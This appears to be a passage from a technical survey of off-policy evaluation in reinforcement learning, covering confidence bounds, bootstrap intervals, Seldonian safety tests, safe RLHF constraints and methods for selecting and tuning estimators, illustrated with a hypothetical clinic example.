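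$$\Pr(\bar X-J\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_i-J)}\big]\le e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2b^2/8}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon/b^2$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$. Setting this to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0387. Multiplying by 357 gives a margin of 13.8, for a value that must lie between 0 and 1. If the 1,000 patients had been treated under the doctor's rule itself, every weight would be 1 and the margin would be about 0.04. Reducing the offline margin to 0.1 would take about 19 million records. With twenty decisions and 1,000 records, the margin is about 4,900.

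Doubly robust estimates have the same problem. Jiang and Li note that the same inequality applies to them, but the range still depends on the largest ratios. They add that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations instead.

### Tightening the bound

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible weight, which may never occur. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses the second moment of the weights instead, through Cantelli's inequality. For returns of at most 1, the margin is

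$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]}{n}}$$

For the clinic that is 1.6, far better than 13.8 and still no use.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, got much further by capping the weighted returns. The downward bias of clipping is harmless in a lower bound. With $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ and sample variance $\hat V_c$, their bound for a single cap is

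$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_c\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bound no longer depends on the largest possible weight. Lowering the cap $c$ shrinks both penalties but also lowers $\bar Y$, so an intermediate cap gives the best bound. The theorem requires a fixed cap, so the analyst can't choose it using the same records that the bound is computed from. Instead, they use a twentieth of the log to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound.

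One test of this approach used 100,000 episodes of a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to escape a valley, with 20 decisions per episode. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest possible weighted return was above a billion, but the largest observed was about 316.

| Method | What sets the margin | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return | −5,831,000 |
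| Empirical Bernstein | The same, and the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest weighted return observed | 0.055 |
| Capped returns | The cap, and the sample variance | 0.154 |

The choice of inequality can matter more than the amount of data, but even a good inequality can't make up for missing information. In the clinic, a cap of about 4 gives a typical lower bound of 0.10 for a policy worth 0.60. In a simulated advertising task built from real data, again with 20 decisions, the new policy earned 0.086 clicks per visitor against 0.0765 for the old one. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million episodes to establish any improvement at 95% confidence. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could realistically collect that many, but most clinics could not.

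Other bounds avoid products of ratios or normalise them. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) derived a lower bound for weighted importance sampling in one-decision problems and found it tighter than its main competitors. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) bounds the policy's value using all the value functions in a chosen class that satisfy the Bellman equation closely enough given the data. The highest and lowest policy values among them form the interval, which can be much shorter but relies on the class containing the true value function.

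Concentration bounds hold at their stated confidence level when their assumptions are met. Missing overlap does not invalidate the capped bound if returns are never negative, because leaving out part of what the target policy does can only lower the average. Wrong behaviour probabilities are a serious problem because they can push the bound above the policy's true value. In the earlier example, recording a fair coin as 0.45 made a policy worth 0.60 look worth about 1.4, and more records would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong bound. Changes in the patient population and forged records can also make the bound too high.

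### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much the result of any estimator would vary between logs by resampling the existing log. The analyst draws 1,000 records at random with replacement from a log of 1,000, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the estimate. After repeating this 2,000 times, the analyst uses the 5th percentile of the estimates as a 95% lower bound.

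*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) calls bootstrap confidence bounds "semi-safe". A concentration bound keeps the error rate at or below 5%, whereas a bootstrap bound is designed to have an error rate of about 5%, with no guarantee in a finite sample. Bootstrap bounds need far less data, however. The paper cites earlier work in which bootstrapping importance-weighted returns improved data efficiency tenfold over concentration inequalities. Its own bootstrap methods, which use a fitted model, were more efficient still.

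The evidence that bootstrap bounds are accurate is weaker for long episodes, because their weighted returns can vary far more than the data used to test the bounds. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) repeatedly drew samples of 20 to 2,000 from a skewed distribution, 100,000 times, and measured each method's error rate, which is how often its 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean. The concentration bound never did. A bound from Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as samples grew. A bootstrap bound corrected for skew had an error rate near 5% at all sample sizes. The paper describes the distribution's tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the distribution's standard deviation is only 0.7 times its mean, compared with about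 13 times for the clinic's weighted returns.

With weights like the clinic's, a lower bound is safer than an upper bound. About 38% of logs contain no patient who matched the doctor's rule in all ten weeks, and resampling can't create one. The estimate from such a log is usually too low, so a lower bound on benefit tends to be conservative. If the return instead counted weeks with side effects and the clinic wanted an upper limit, the 95% limit from a typical log of this kind would be about 0.53 when the truth is 0.60. The clinic can avoid this by scoring weeks without side effects and putting a lower bound on those.

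A bootstrap also can't detect bias that every resample shares. The model that ignored last week's dose estimated the wearing-off drug's value at 0.62, but the true value was 0.44. Bootstrapping that model would give an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.63. Hanna and colleagues therefore offer a second version built on the weighted doubly robust estimator, which converges to the true value even if the model doesn't.

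Bootstrap intervals can also be unreliable when logs are small. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that the bootstrap is valid given enough data and coverage, but acknowledges that often neither condition holds in practice. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) finds that intervals tend to be too narrow with 10 episodes and recommends using more than 50.

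### Generating new episodes from a fitted model

In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace resampling with simulation. They estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the log, then use this fitted environment to generate new logs of the same size under the behaviour policy. They apply the original estimator to each simulated log and use the resulting distribution of errors to set the interval. The simulated episodes can join pieces of different real ones, so the method also works with fragments of episodes. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the intervals reach their nominal accuracy as the log grows, provided the log covers every state and action that the target policy reaches.

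They tested it 100 times in each of two small environments. One had two states, two actions and ten steps, and the policies differed only moderately. The other was cliff-walking, in which an agent with unreliable steps crosses a grid, losing 1 per move and 50 for falling off the edge. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value, with the average width in brackets.

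| Environment and log size | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, 50 episodes | 0.91 (2.98) | 0.93 (3.29) | 0.89 (2.13) |
| Two states, 100 episodes | 0.92 (1.53) | 0.93 (1.77) | 0.93 (1.36) |
| Cliff, 50 episodes | 0.93 (944) | 0.99 (2,370) | 0.72 (687) |
| Cliff, 100 episodes | 0.99 (66.5) | 1.00 (264) | 0.86 (95.9) |
| Cliff, 200 episodes | 0.94 (5.56) | 0.90 (5.54) | 0.88 (5.57) |
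| Cliff, 500 episodes | 0.93 (3.52) | 0.95 (3.49) | 0.95 (3.50) |

In the two-state environment, the new method gives shorter intervals with little loss of accuracy. The cliff results are less favourable than the paper's summary, which describes a clear advantage in efficiency. At 50 episodes, more than a quarter of the new method's intervals miss the true value, far too many to be chance in 100 repetitions. At 100 episodes, its intervals are wider and less accurate than those from resampling whole episodes, and at 200 they are equally wide and still less accurate. None of the methods is much use at 50 episodes, because an interval hundreds of points wide can't guide a decision when the penalty for a fall is 50. With 50 episodes from the target policy itself, Wang and colleagues got intervals about 10 points wide that contained the true value 94% of the time.

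### The Seldonian safety test

A lower bound becomes a deployment rule in the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. For the clinic, $g(\pi)=0.60-J(\pi)$. An algorithm $a$ that turns a log $D$ into a policy is Seldonian if

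$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta$$

The probability is over logs, so this guarantee applies to the algorithm and not to any one policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* describes one version of the algorithm.

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use only the training set to find one candidate policy, preferring candidates that look likely to pass.
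3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is above the required level. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the existing policy stays in place.

Thomas and colleagues simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes, with each day as an episode, and required that a new insulin policy not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A conventional algorithm often broke this requirement, although its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data.

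Testing on fresh data is essential. Suppose the clinic trains sixteen policies, all slightly worse than current practice, and tests each one on the full log with a 5% error rate. At least one bad policy would pass 56% of the time if the tests were independent, and 80% of the time in the worst case. If the list of policies is fixed in advance, reducing the error rate for each test to 5%/16 corrects for this but widens a Hoeffding margin by 39%. A learning algorithm, however, searches a huge set of policies rather than a short list, and favours those that happen to agree with the treatment of patients who did well by luck. Testing the chosen policy on the same patients counts that luck again.

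Reusing the test set after a candidate fails causes the same problem, because the next candidate then depends on that set. Thomas and colleagues knowingly accept this in a version that updates its policy repeatedly, to avoid discarding old test data. They expected their bounds to be conservative enough to outweigh the added error, and in their experiments they were. The share of bad policies that passed was zero in two tasks and below 0.6% in the third, against an allowed 5%.

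### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the procedure to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. Chittepu and colleagues also train a separate cost model on judgements of which response is more harmful. During training, the candidate language model has to satisfy a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost. It then answers held-out prompts and passes if the upper confidence bound on its average cost, from a t-test, is below the threshold.

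This test needs no importance weights because the candidate itself can produce the test data. Generating a response to a stored prompt takes little compute and harms nobody, and a few thousand prompts give a tight bound.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and an allowed failure rate of 10%, every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe on a larger held-out set. Thirty successes barely support the claim that the failure rate is below 10%, because a true rate of 9.5% would produce 30 successes in a row one time in twenty. A second experiment, with a larger model and 4,000 test prompts, used five successively lower cost thresholds. The older method, which has no safety test, produced unsafe models at the two lowest thresholds, while the new method produced safe models at all five. Each result in the second experiment comes from a single run.

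The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so it limits actual harm only to the extent that those scores measure harm accurately. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it rated the new method's response less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues note that this assumption could fail, for example, if users rephrase requests to avoid detection.

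### Adjusting the policy instead of rejecting it

A Seldonian test accepts a candidate or returns nothing. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, look for a compromise between a new policy $\pi$ and a policy $\pi_0$ that is already known to be safe. They limit how far the new policy can favour any action:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)$$

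For one weekly decision in the clinic, let $\pi_0$ choose the treatment by coin flip and let $\pi$ be the doctor's rule. With $\beta=0.2$, the resulting policy is still the coin flip. With $\beta=0.6$, it gives the doctor's preferred treatment with probability 0.75, and with $\beta=1.8$, it is the doctor's rule.

The method chooses $\beta$ using outcomes recorded under the safe policy. Starting from the smallest value, it reweights those outcomes to estimate the risk at each $\beta$, adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. It selects the last value before the estimate first exceeds the user's tolerance $\alpha$. Weak evidence leads to a small $\beta$, so the user gets a policy close to the safe one rather than a refusal.

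The guarantee is weaker, however. It limits the expected loss, averaged over contexts and calibration data, to $\alpha$ plus a term that grows with how much $\beta$ would change if one data point were different. Suppose $\alpha=0.10$, and nine logs in ten lead to a policy with a risk of 0.05 while the tenth leads to one with a risk of 0.50. The average is 0.095, within the limit. A Seldonian algorithm with $\delta=0.05$ could not produce these results, because 10% of the policies exceed the limit and it allows at most 5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

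In one experiment, which involved designing sequences under hidden constraints, more than 80% of an uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon invalid. Control kept the share of invalid proposals near the chosen level. With tolerances above 0.6, the search also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A clinic could hardly accept a tolerance that high, so this gain may not carry over to clinical use.

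### How many good policies a test rejects

A test with an error rate far below the permitted 5% is stricter than its user asked for, and it rejects good policies as a result. In the car task, the concentration bound needed 900 episodes to approve a change, while the bootstrap could approve one with 50.

Even a test with an error rate of exactly 5% rejects many improvements when estimates are noisy. Suppose current practice is worth exactly 0.60 and errors are normally distributed. With weighted importance sampling, an offline estimate from the clinic's 1,000 records has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The mean outcome of 100 new patients treated under the doctor's rule has a standard deviation of 0.03.

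| True improvement | Chance of passing, 1,000 old records | Chance of passing, 100 new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 64% | nearly 100% |

A rule that gives patients an extra half-week without symptoms in every ten weeks would fail the offline test 87% of the time. "No solution found" is therefore very weak evidence against a policy when the log is small. The framework counts this outcome as safe, which is reasonable if current practice is acceptable but much less reasonable if it is already doing harm. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends checking coverage first and, where it is poor, reporting an interval and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

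A small trial is often the better test where it is ethical. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) counts how many of 100 test episodes exceed a cost budget and derives an exact upper limit on the probability of a violation. With no violations in 100 episodes, the 95% limit is 3%. Repeating the evaluation with 2,000 episodes left all fifteen verdicts of safe or unsafe unchanged. The paper reports seventy-five such limits but does not claim that they all hold at once.

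The clinic could also move in stages, adopting a modest change that passes the test and using the new records to test a larger one. Thomas and colleagues compared a single update with repeated small updates on the car task with 200 episodes, using the t-test and the bootstrap. The single update reached a normalised return of about 0.6, while repeated small updates reached between 0.7 and 0.86 because each new policy collected data closer to the policies tested next.

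## Choosing an estimator and ranking policies without the true values

A clinic with sixteen candidate policies has to choose an estimator and then a policy, with no true values to check either choice against. How good the estimates need to be depends on what the clinic will do with them.

### Estimating, ranking and picking

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat estimating values, ranking policies and picking a good one as separate tasks. They score value estimates by their average absolute error. For ranking they use rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. With $N$ policies and no ties, Spearman's version is

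$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank by estimate and its rank by true value. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random orders average 0.

For picking they use regret at $k$, the gap between the best candidate and the best of the $k$ candidates with the highest estimates:

$$\mathrm{Regret@}k=\max_i V_i-\max_{j\in\text{top }k}V_j$$

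With $k=1$, regret is the loss from deploying the top-ranked policy. A larger $k$ suits a clinic that can try a few policies on patients and keep the best. Many papers divide regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose five policies have true values of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The table scores three sets of estimates for them.

| Estimates, in the same order | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret at 1 | Regret at 2 |
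|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.75, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first row, a constant bias of 0.15 doesn't change the ranking, so the clinic still picks the best policy. But if current practice is worth 0.60, even the worst policy appears to beat it. The estimates in the last row have a third of the first row's error, yet they lead the clinic to pick the worst policy.

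Regret also depends heavily on $k$, as the last row shows. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) uses $k=3$ and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses $k=1$, so their regrets aren't directly comparable.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose 20 policies are all worth 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of them is not. Its expected error is

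$$10\int x\cdot 20\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx\approx 18.7$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. The integrand uses the density of the largest of 20 errors: any one of them equals $x$ and the other 19 are smaller. The winning policy therefore looks as if it were worth about 79. With 10 candidates the excess is about 15, and with 100 it is about 25.

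Choosing the policy with the highest estimate can still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10, that policy is on average 13 points better than a random candidate. However, its estimate is on average 13 points too high, and the best candidate is on average 5 or 6 points better than the chosen policy.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate works much less well when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose ten policies close to the log are worth 60 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while ten policies far from the log are worth 50 and their errors have a standard deviation of 20. About 95% of the time, the highest estimate belongs to one of the worse policies.

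### Errors that policies share

These calculations assume independent errors, but the clinic scores every candidate with the same 1,000 records. If those patients responded unusually well, all the estimates will tend to be too high. Similar policies also give large weights to the same patients. For example, the doctor's rule gives the preferred treatment with probability 0.9, and a milder version gives it with probability 0.8. Over ten decisions, and with returns unrelated to the weights as before, the errors of their ordinary importance sampling estimates have a correlation of 0.92. A rule with the opposite preferences gives large weights to different patients, so its error is almost uncorrelated with theirs.

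If every pair of the 20 errors has a correlation of 0.8, each error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 8.9 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 4.5. Only the individual parts affect which policy ranks first, so the excess from selection falls from 19 to about 8. The shared part remains in every estimate, so comparing the candidates can't reveal it.

Estimating the difference between two policies from the same log can be more precise than evaluating each on a separate log, because errors shared by the two estimates cancel. Suppose 1,000 patients each receive one of two treatments by coin flip, and two fixed rules agree on the treatment for about 90% of patients. For the other 10%, one rule succeeds 75% of the time and the other 45%, so their values differ by 0.03. Each value estimate has a standard error of about 0.029, so their 95% intervals would largely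 overlap. Subtracting the estimates patient by patient cancels the contributions of patients on whom the rules agree. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.015, compared with 0.041 for estimates from two separate logs. Matching that precision with separate logs would take seven times as many patients in each.

Bias can cancel too. Dereventsov, Daws and Webster (2021), in *Offline Policy Comparison under Limited Historical Agent-Environment Interactions*, argue that with very few records, analysts should rank policies instead of estimating their values, because a bias that all the policies share doesn't change their order. For one-decision problems, they propose a doubly robust estimator without the division by the behaviour policy's probabilities:

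$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_i)+\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,\big(r_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat R$ is a reward model, and $\hat V(s_i)$ is the average reward it predicts for patient $i$ under the policy. Dropping the division avoids huge weights and removes the need for the behaviour probabilities. The method's guarantee assumes that every action is equally likely to appear across repeated logs. If that fails, the bias may differ between policies. Suppose a log gives a drug to 95% of patients, and the reward model overstates every outcome by 0.2. The estimate for "always give the drug" is only 0.01 too high, because the log corrects nearly all the error. The estimate for "never give it" is 0.19 too high, which gives that policy a false advantage of 0.18.

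Direct comparison therefore helps most when the candidates rely on the same parts of the log, but it can't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

### When picking is as hard as estimating

*When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves that picking the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than estimating every policy's value. The proof turns any reliable selection method into an evaluation method.

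1. Add a new first decision to the task. One action ends the episode with a known payment $r$, and the other starts the original task under the target policy.
2. Ask the selection method to choose between the two. Its choice shows whether the target policy's value is above or below $r$, apart from a small tolerance.
3. Move $r$ to the middle of the remaining range and repeat.

Policy selection can be used to estimate a policy's value by repeatedly choosing between that policy and others whose values are known. If the value lies between 0 and 1, seven such comparisons locate it to within about 0.01. So if selection needed few records, evaluation would too, but without further assumptions evaluation can need a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. With two actions, going from ten decisions to twenty multiplies the lower bound on the records needed for selection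 by about 1,000.

An analyst who can evaluate one policy accurately can select among many with little more data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Despite the theorem, selection is sometimes easy. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even if nobody can estimate their common value. The theorem's hard case compares the target policy with a known payment, which has no estimation error to cancel the error in the target's estimate. Candidates trained on the same log by similar methods often share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when they are compared, which makes selection more likely to succeed.

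In experiments, estimated values have ranked policies well in some cases and poorly in others. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) ranked policies by their estimated values at the start of an episode. For two algorithms that keep policies close to the logged behaviour, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks. For an algorithm without that restraint, it was quite low on the hardest tasks, which involved simulated walking. Liu and colleagues used one algorithm with different settings to train 90 policies on logs from Atari video games, and FQE ranked them poorly. When they split a log of one million steps evenly between training and selection, no method consistently beat picking a policy at random.

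### Two benchmarks from 2021

Two large comparisons from 2021 show how methods performed at the time. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Voloshin, Le and colleagues, used the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) to compare 33 methods on eight environments, from small graphs to an Atari driving game. The study varied the horizon, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the difference between the policies, and counted how often each method came within 10% of the best result.

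| Method | Share of conditions near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% |
| FQE alone | 23.7% |
| State ratios | 19.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust with FQE | 17.8% |
| MAGIC with a multi-step version of FQE | 17.3% |

No method was consistently best, and even the most successful one was outside the top group 70% of the time. Voloshin and colleagues recommend FQE when data are limited. Methods that add importance weights to a fitted value function gained most when data were plentiful or when the recorded state omitted something important. Learned models of the environment were among the worst methods in complex tasks. In the driving game, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no method based on fitted values or models convincingly beat a simple average of the logged returns.

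They also tested the belief that horizon matters most. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, they raised the largest possible importance weight to the same level in two ways. Longer episodes made the error about 10 times as large, while a larger difference between the policies made it about 100 times as large.

The Deep OPE benchmark, by Fu and colleagues, has larger tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a humanoid body. Each task comes with a log and 10 to 96 candidate policies. Fu and colleagues ran every candidate for at least 1,000 episodes to get reference values. In one half of the benchmark, the logs have broad coverage and the candidates were trained on them. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as human operators and random exploration, and the candidates learned by interacting with the environment, so their behaviour often overlaps much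 less with the logs. The benchmark withholds the behaviour policy's probabilities, which many real logs also lack.

Learned models later did much better than the COBS results suggested. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) tested a learned model on Deep OPE. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* describes another, the energy-based transition model of 2024, as the state of the art on Deep OPE, well ahead of earlier methods.

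### Tuning without a reference value

Every estimator has settings, such as the size of a network, the length of training or the cap on the weights. In ordinary prediction, an analyst tries several settings and keeps the one that best predicts held-out outcomes. That doesn't work here, because held-out records contain the behaviour policy's returns, not the target policy's value. Checking an FQE estimate seems to require a better estimate, which would come from an estimator with its own settings. Voloshin and colleagues had no validation signal to tune with, so they took their settings from publications, released code or the methods' creators.

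The temporal-difference error, $Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',a')$, measures how far a prediction is from the observed reward plus the discounted next prediction. Its mean square over held-out records is a flawed substitute for comparing $Q$ with the true values, because it penalises even a correct function when outcomes are unpredictable.

Suppose a patient starts treatment and is equally likely to be well or ill in the second week, when a well patient earns a reward of 1 and an ill one earns 0. The correct predictions are 0.5 at the start, 1 for a well patient and 0 for an ill one. If the first-week prediction is tested against the second-week prediction, and the second-week prediction against the reward, the squared errors total 0.25 on average, all from the first week's uncertainty. Wrong predictions of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.25 total 0.135, because their second-week values are closer together and make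 the first week look more predictable. Held-out testing would therefore select the wrong function, however large the log.

An analyst can avoid this by fitting a further regression that predicts the average temporal-difference error in each state. Liu and colleagues give this regression fixed targets, so they can choose its settings by ordinary held-out testing. They then select the candidate value function with the smallest estimated average error. The method works only if one candidate is close to the optimal value function and the log covers an optimal policy. For example, a function equal to 100 times the optimal one would choose optimal actions, but the method would reject it because of its huge error.

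In two simple control tasks, this method often beat FQE on small logs, where FQE tended to fail by greatly overestimating one candidate. Picking ten candidates with FQE and then choosing among them with the error-based method worked consistently well, probably because FQE's top ten usually included good policies even when its first choice was bad.

### Cross-validation with an unbiased estimate

Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, use a noisy but unbiased estimate in place of the missing true value. If $\tilde V$ is an unbiased estimate from held-out records and $\hat V$ comes from the estimator under test, then

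$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V-\tilde V)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V-V)^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\tilde V)$$

when the two sets of records are independent. With held-out sets of equal size, the last term is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the smallest average gap also has the smallest mean squared error.

Cief and colleagues split the log at random ten times and give the noisier of the two estimates more records. They select the estimator with the lowest average gap plus one standard error, which makes them less likely to pick one that did well by luck. They tested the method on nine public datasets, turned into one-decision problems, with 90 combinations of dataset and policies. When they used it to choose both the estimator and its settings, the mean squared error was about a tenth of that of PAS-IF, an earlier selection method. For tuning a single estimator, formulas derived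 from theory generally worked best where they existed, and cross-validation often matched them.

Averaging over ten splits reduces the error that comes from how the log was divided, but not the error that comes from which data the log happens to contain. Longer tasks, which Cief and colleagues leave to future work, are harder because the reference estimate becomes noisier. In the clinic example, per-decision importance sampling on half of the log has a standard deviation of about 0.11 with ten decisions and 0.7 with twenty. That is too much noise to distinguish an estimator with a bias of 0.05 from an unbiased one.

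### Combining estimators

*OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted sum of several estimators instead of choosing one. The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1 and minimise $\alpha^\top\hat A\,\alpha$, where $\hat A$ estimates the average products of the estimators' errors. If two estimators have independent errors and mean squared errors of 0.01 and 0.03, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combination has a mean squared error of 0.0075. Weights can be negative. If one estimate is always 0.1 too high and another always 0.2 too high, weights of 2 and −1 remove the bias.

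With the ideal weights, the combination is never worse than its best member, but $\hat A$ has to be estimated without the true value. Nie and colleagues use the bootstrap. They apply each estimator to resampled logs and measure how far the results fall from its estimate on the full log. Like bootstrap intervals, this method misses any bias that every resample shares. In one setting of their sepsis simulator with 200 episodes, the true mean squared error of importance sampling was 0.34, while the bootstrap estimate was 0.006. The bootstrap estimate was too low in all four cases they report.

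The combination still did well in tests. In the sepsis simulator, its error was 10% lower than the best single estimator's in one of four settings and 1–2% lower in the other three. On six logs from simulated robots, its root mean squared error was 10–32% lower than that of the single estimator the bootstrap rated best. With very small logs, it did worse than methods that pick one estimator, because it doesn't discard bad estimators.

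### Bellman tournaments

In October 2026, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, proposed a way to compare value functions without a further regression. They multiply each temporal-difference error by the difference between two candidates and then average, so random outcomes cancel instead of adding to the score. With $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$, candidate $i$'s score against candidate $j$ is

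$$\Big|\overline{h_{ij}(x)\,\big[Q_i(x)-r-\gamma Q_i(x')\big]}\Big|-\tfrac14\Big|\overline{h_{ij}(x)\,\big[h_{ij}(x)-\gamma h_{ij}(x')\big]}\Big|$$

where bars denote averages over held-out records, $x$ is a state and action, and values at $x'$ are averaged over the target policy's next action. The method selects the candidate whose worst score is lowest. If $Q_j$ happens to be correct, $h_{ij}$ is exactly candidate $i$'s error, which makes it a good function for detecting that error. The subtracted term stops a very bad opponent from ruining a good candidate's score.

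In the two-week example, with plenty of data, the worst score is 0 for the correct predictions and 0.027 for the wrong ones. The tournament therefore selects the correct predictions, unlike the squared error.

The guarantee holds only if the averages are large enough to reveal each candidate's error. This condition can fail when the log differs greatly from the target policy's own data. A second version avoids the condition by weighting the records by estimated state-action ratios, but those ratios must be accurate. The table gives average value errors with 3,200 held-out transitions. Errors for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, are in units of return, and the Deep OPE errors are fractions of the range of true policy values.

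| Selection rule | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, learned models | Deep OPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Tournament, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| Best earlier tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.36 | 0.587 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

The earlier tournament has two variants, and each column shows the better one. The new method clearly helps on Hopper. On Deep OPE, all the tournaments are about equally inaccurate, with an average error of roughly 60% of the range from the worst policy to the best. Each of those 220 tests had 60 versions of FQE to choose from. Either few of the versions were accurate, or none of the rules could pick out the accurate ones.

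### Training an estimator on tasks with known answers

Yu and colleagues, also in October 2026, avoid tuning on the new problem. They generate thousands of artificial decision problems, compute the exact value of a target policy in each, and train a neural network to predict that value from a small log. Given the log and target policy from a new problem, the network returns an estimate without further training. In effect, it learns to predict the average true value among the artificial problems that could have produced such a log.

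They tested it on 6,700 combinations of log and policy in four kinds of task, with 4 to 160 episodes per log. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Learned model | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
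| OPERA | 0.985 | 2.279 | 13.200 | 0.482 |
| Pretrained network | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |

The network's error was 20–67% below that of the best conventional method. In the table, FQE's error in the dispatch task was 23 times that of importance sampling, which undermines the advice from COBS to use FQE on small logs. OPERA's error was close to FQE's in every task, as would be expected if FQE varied little between resamples and the bootstrap missed its bias.

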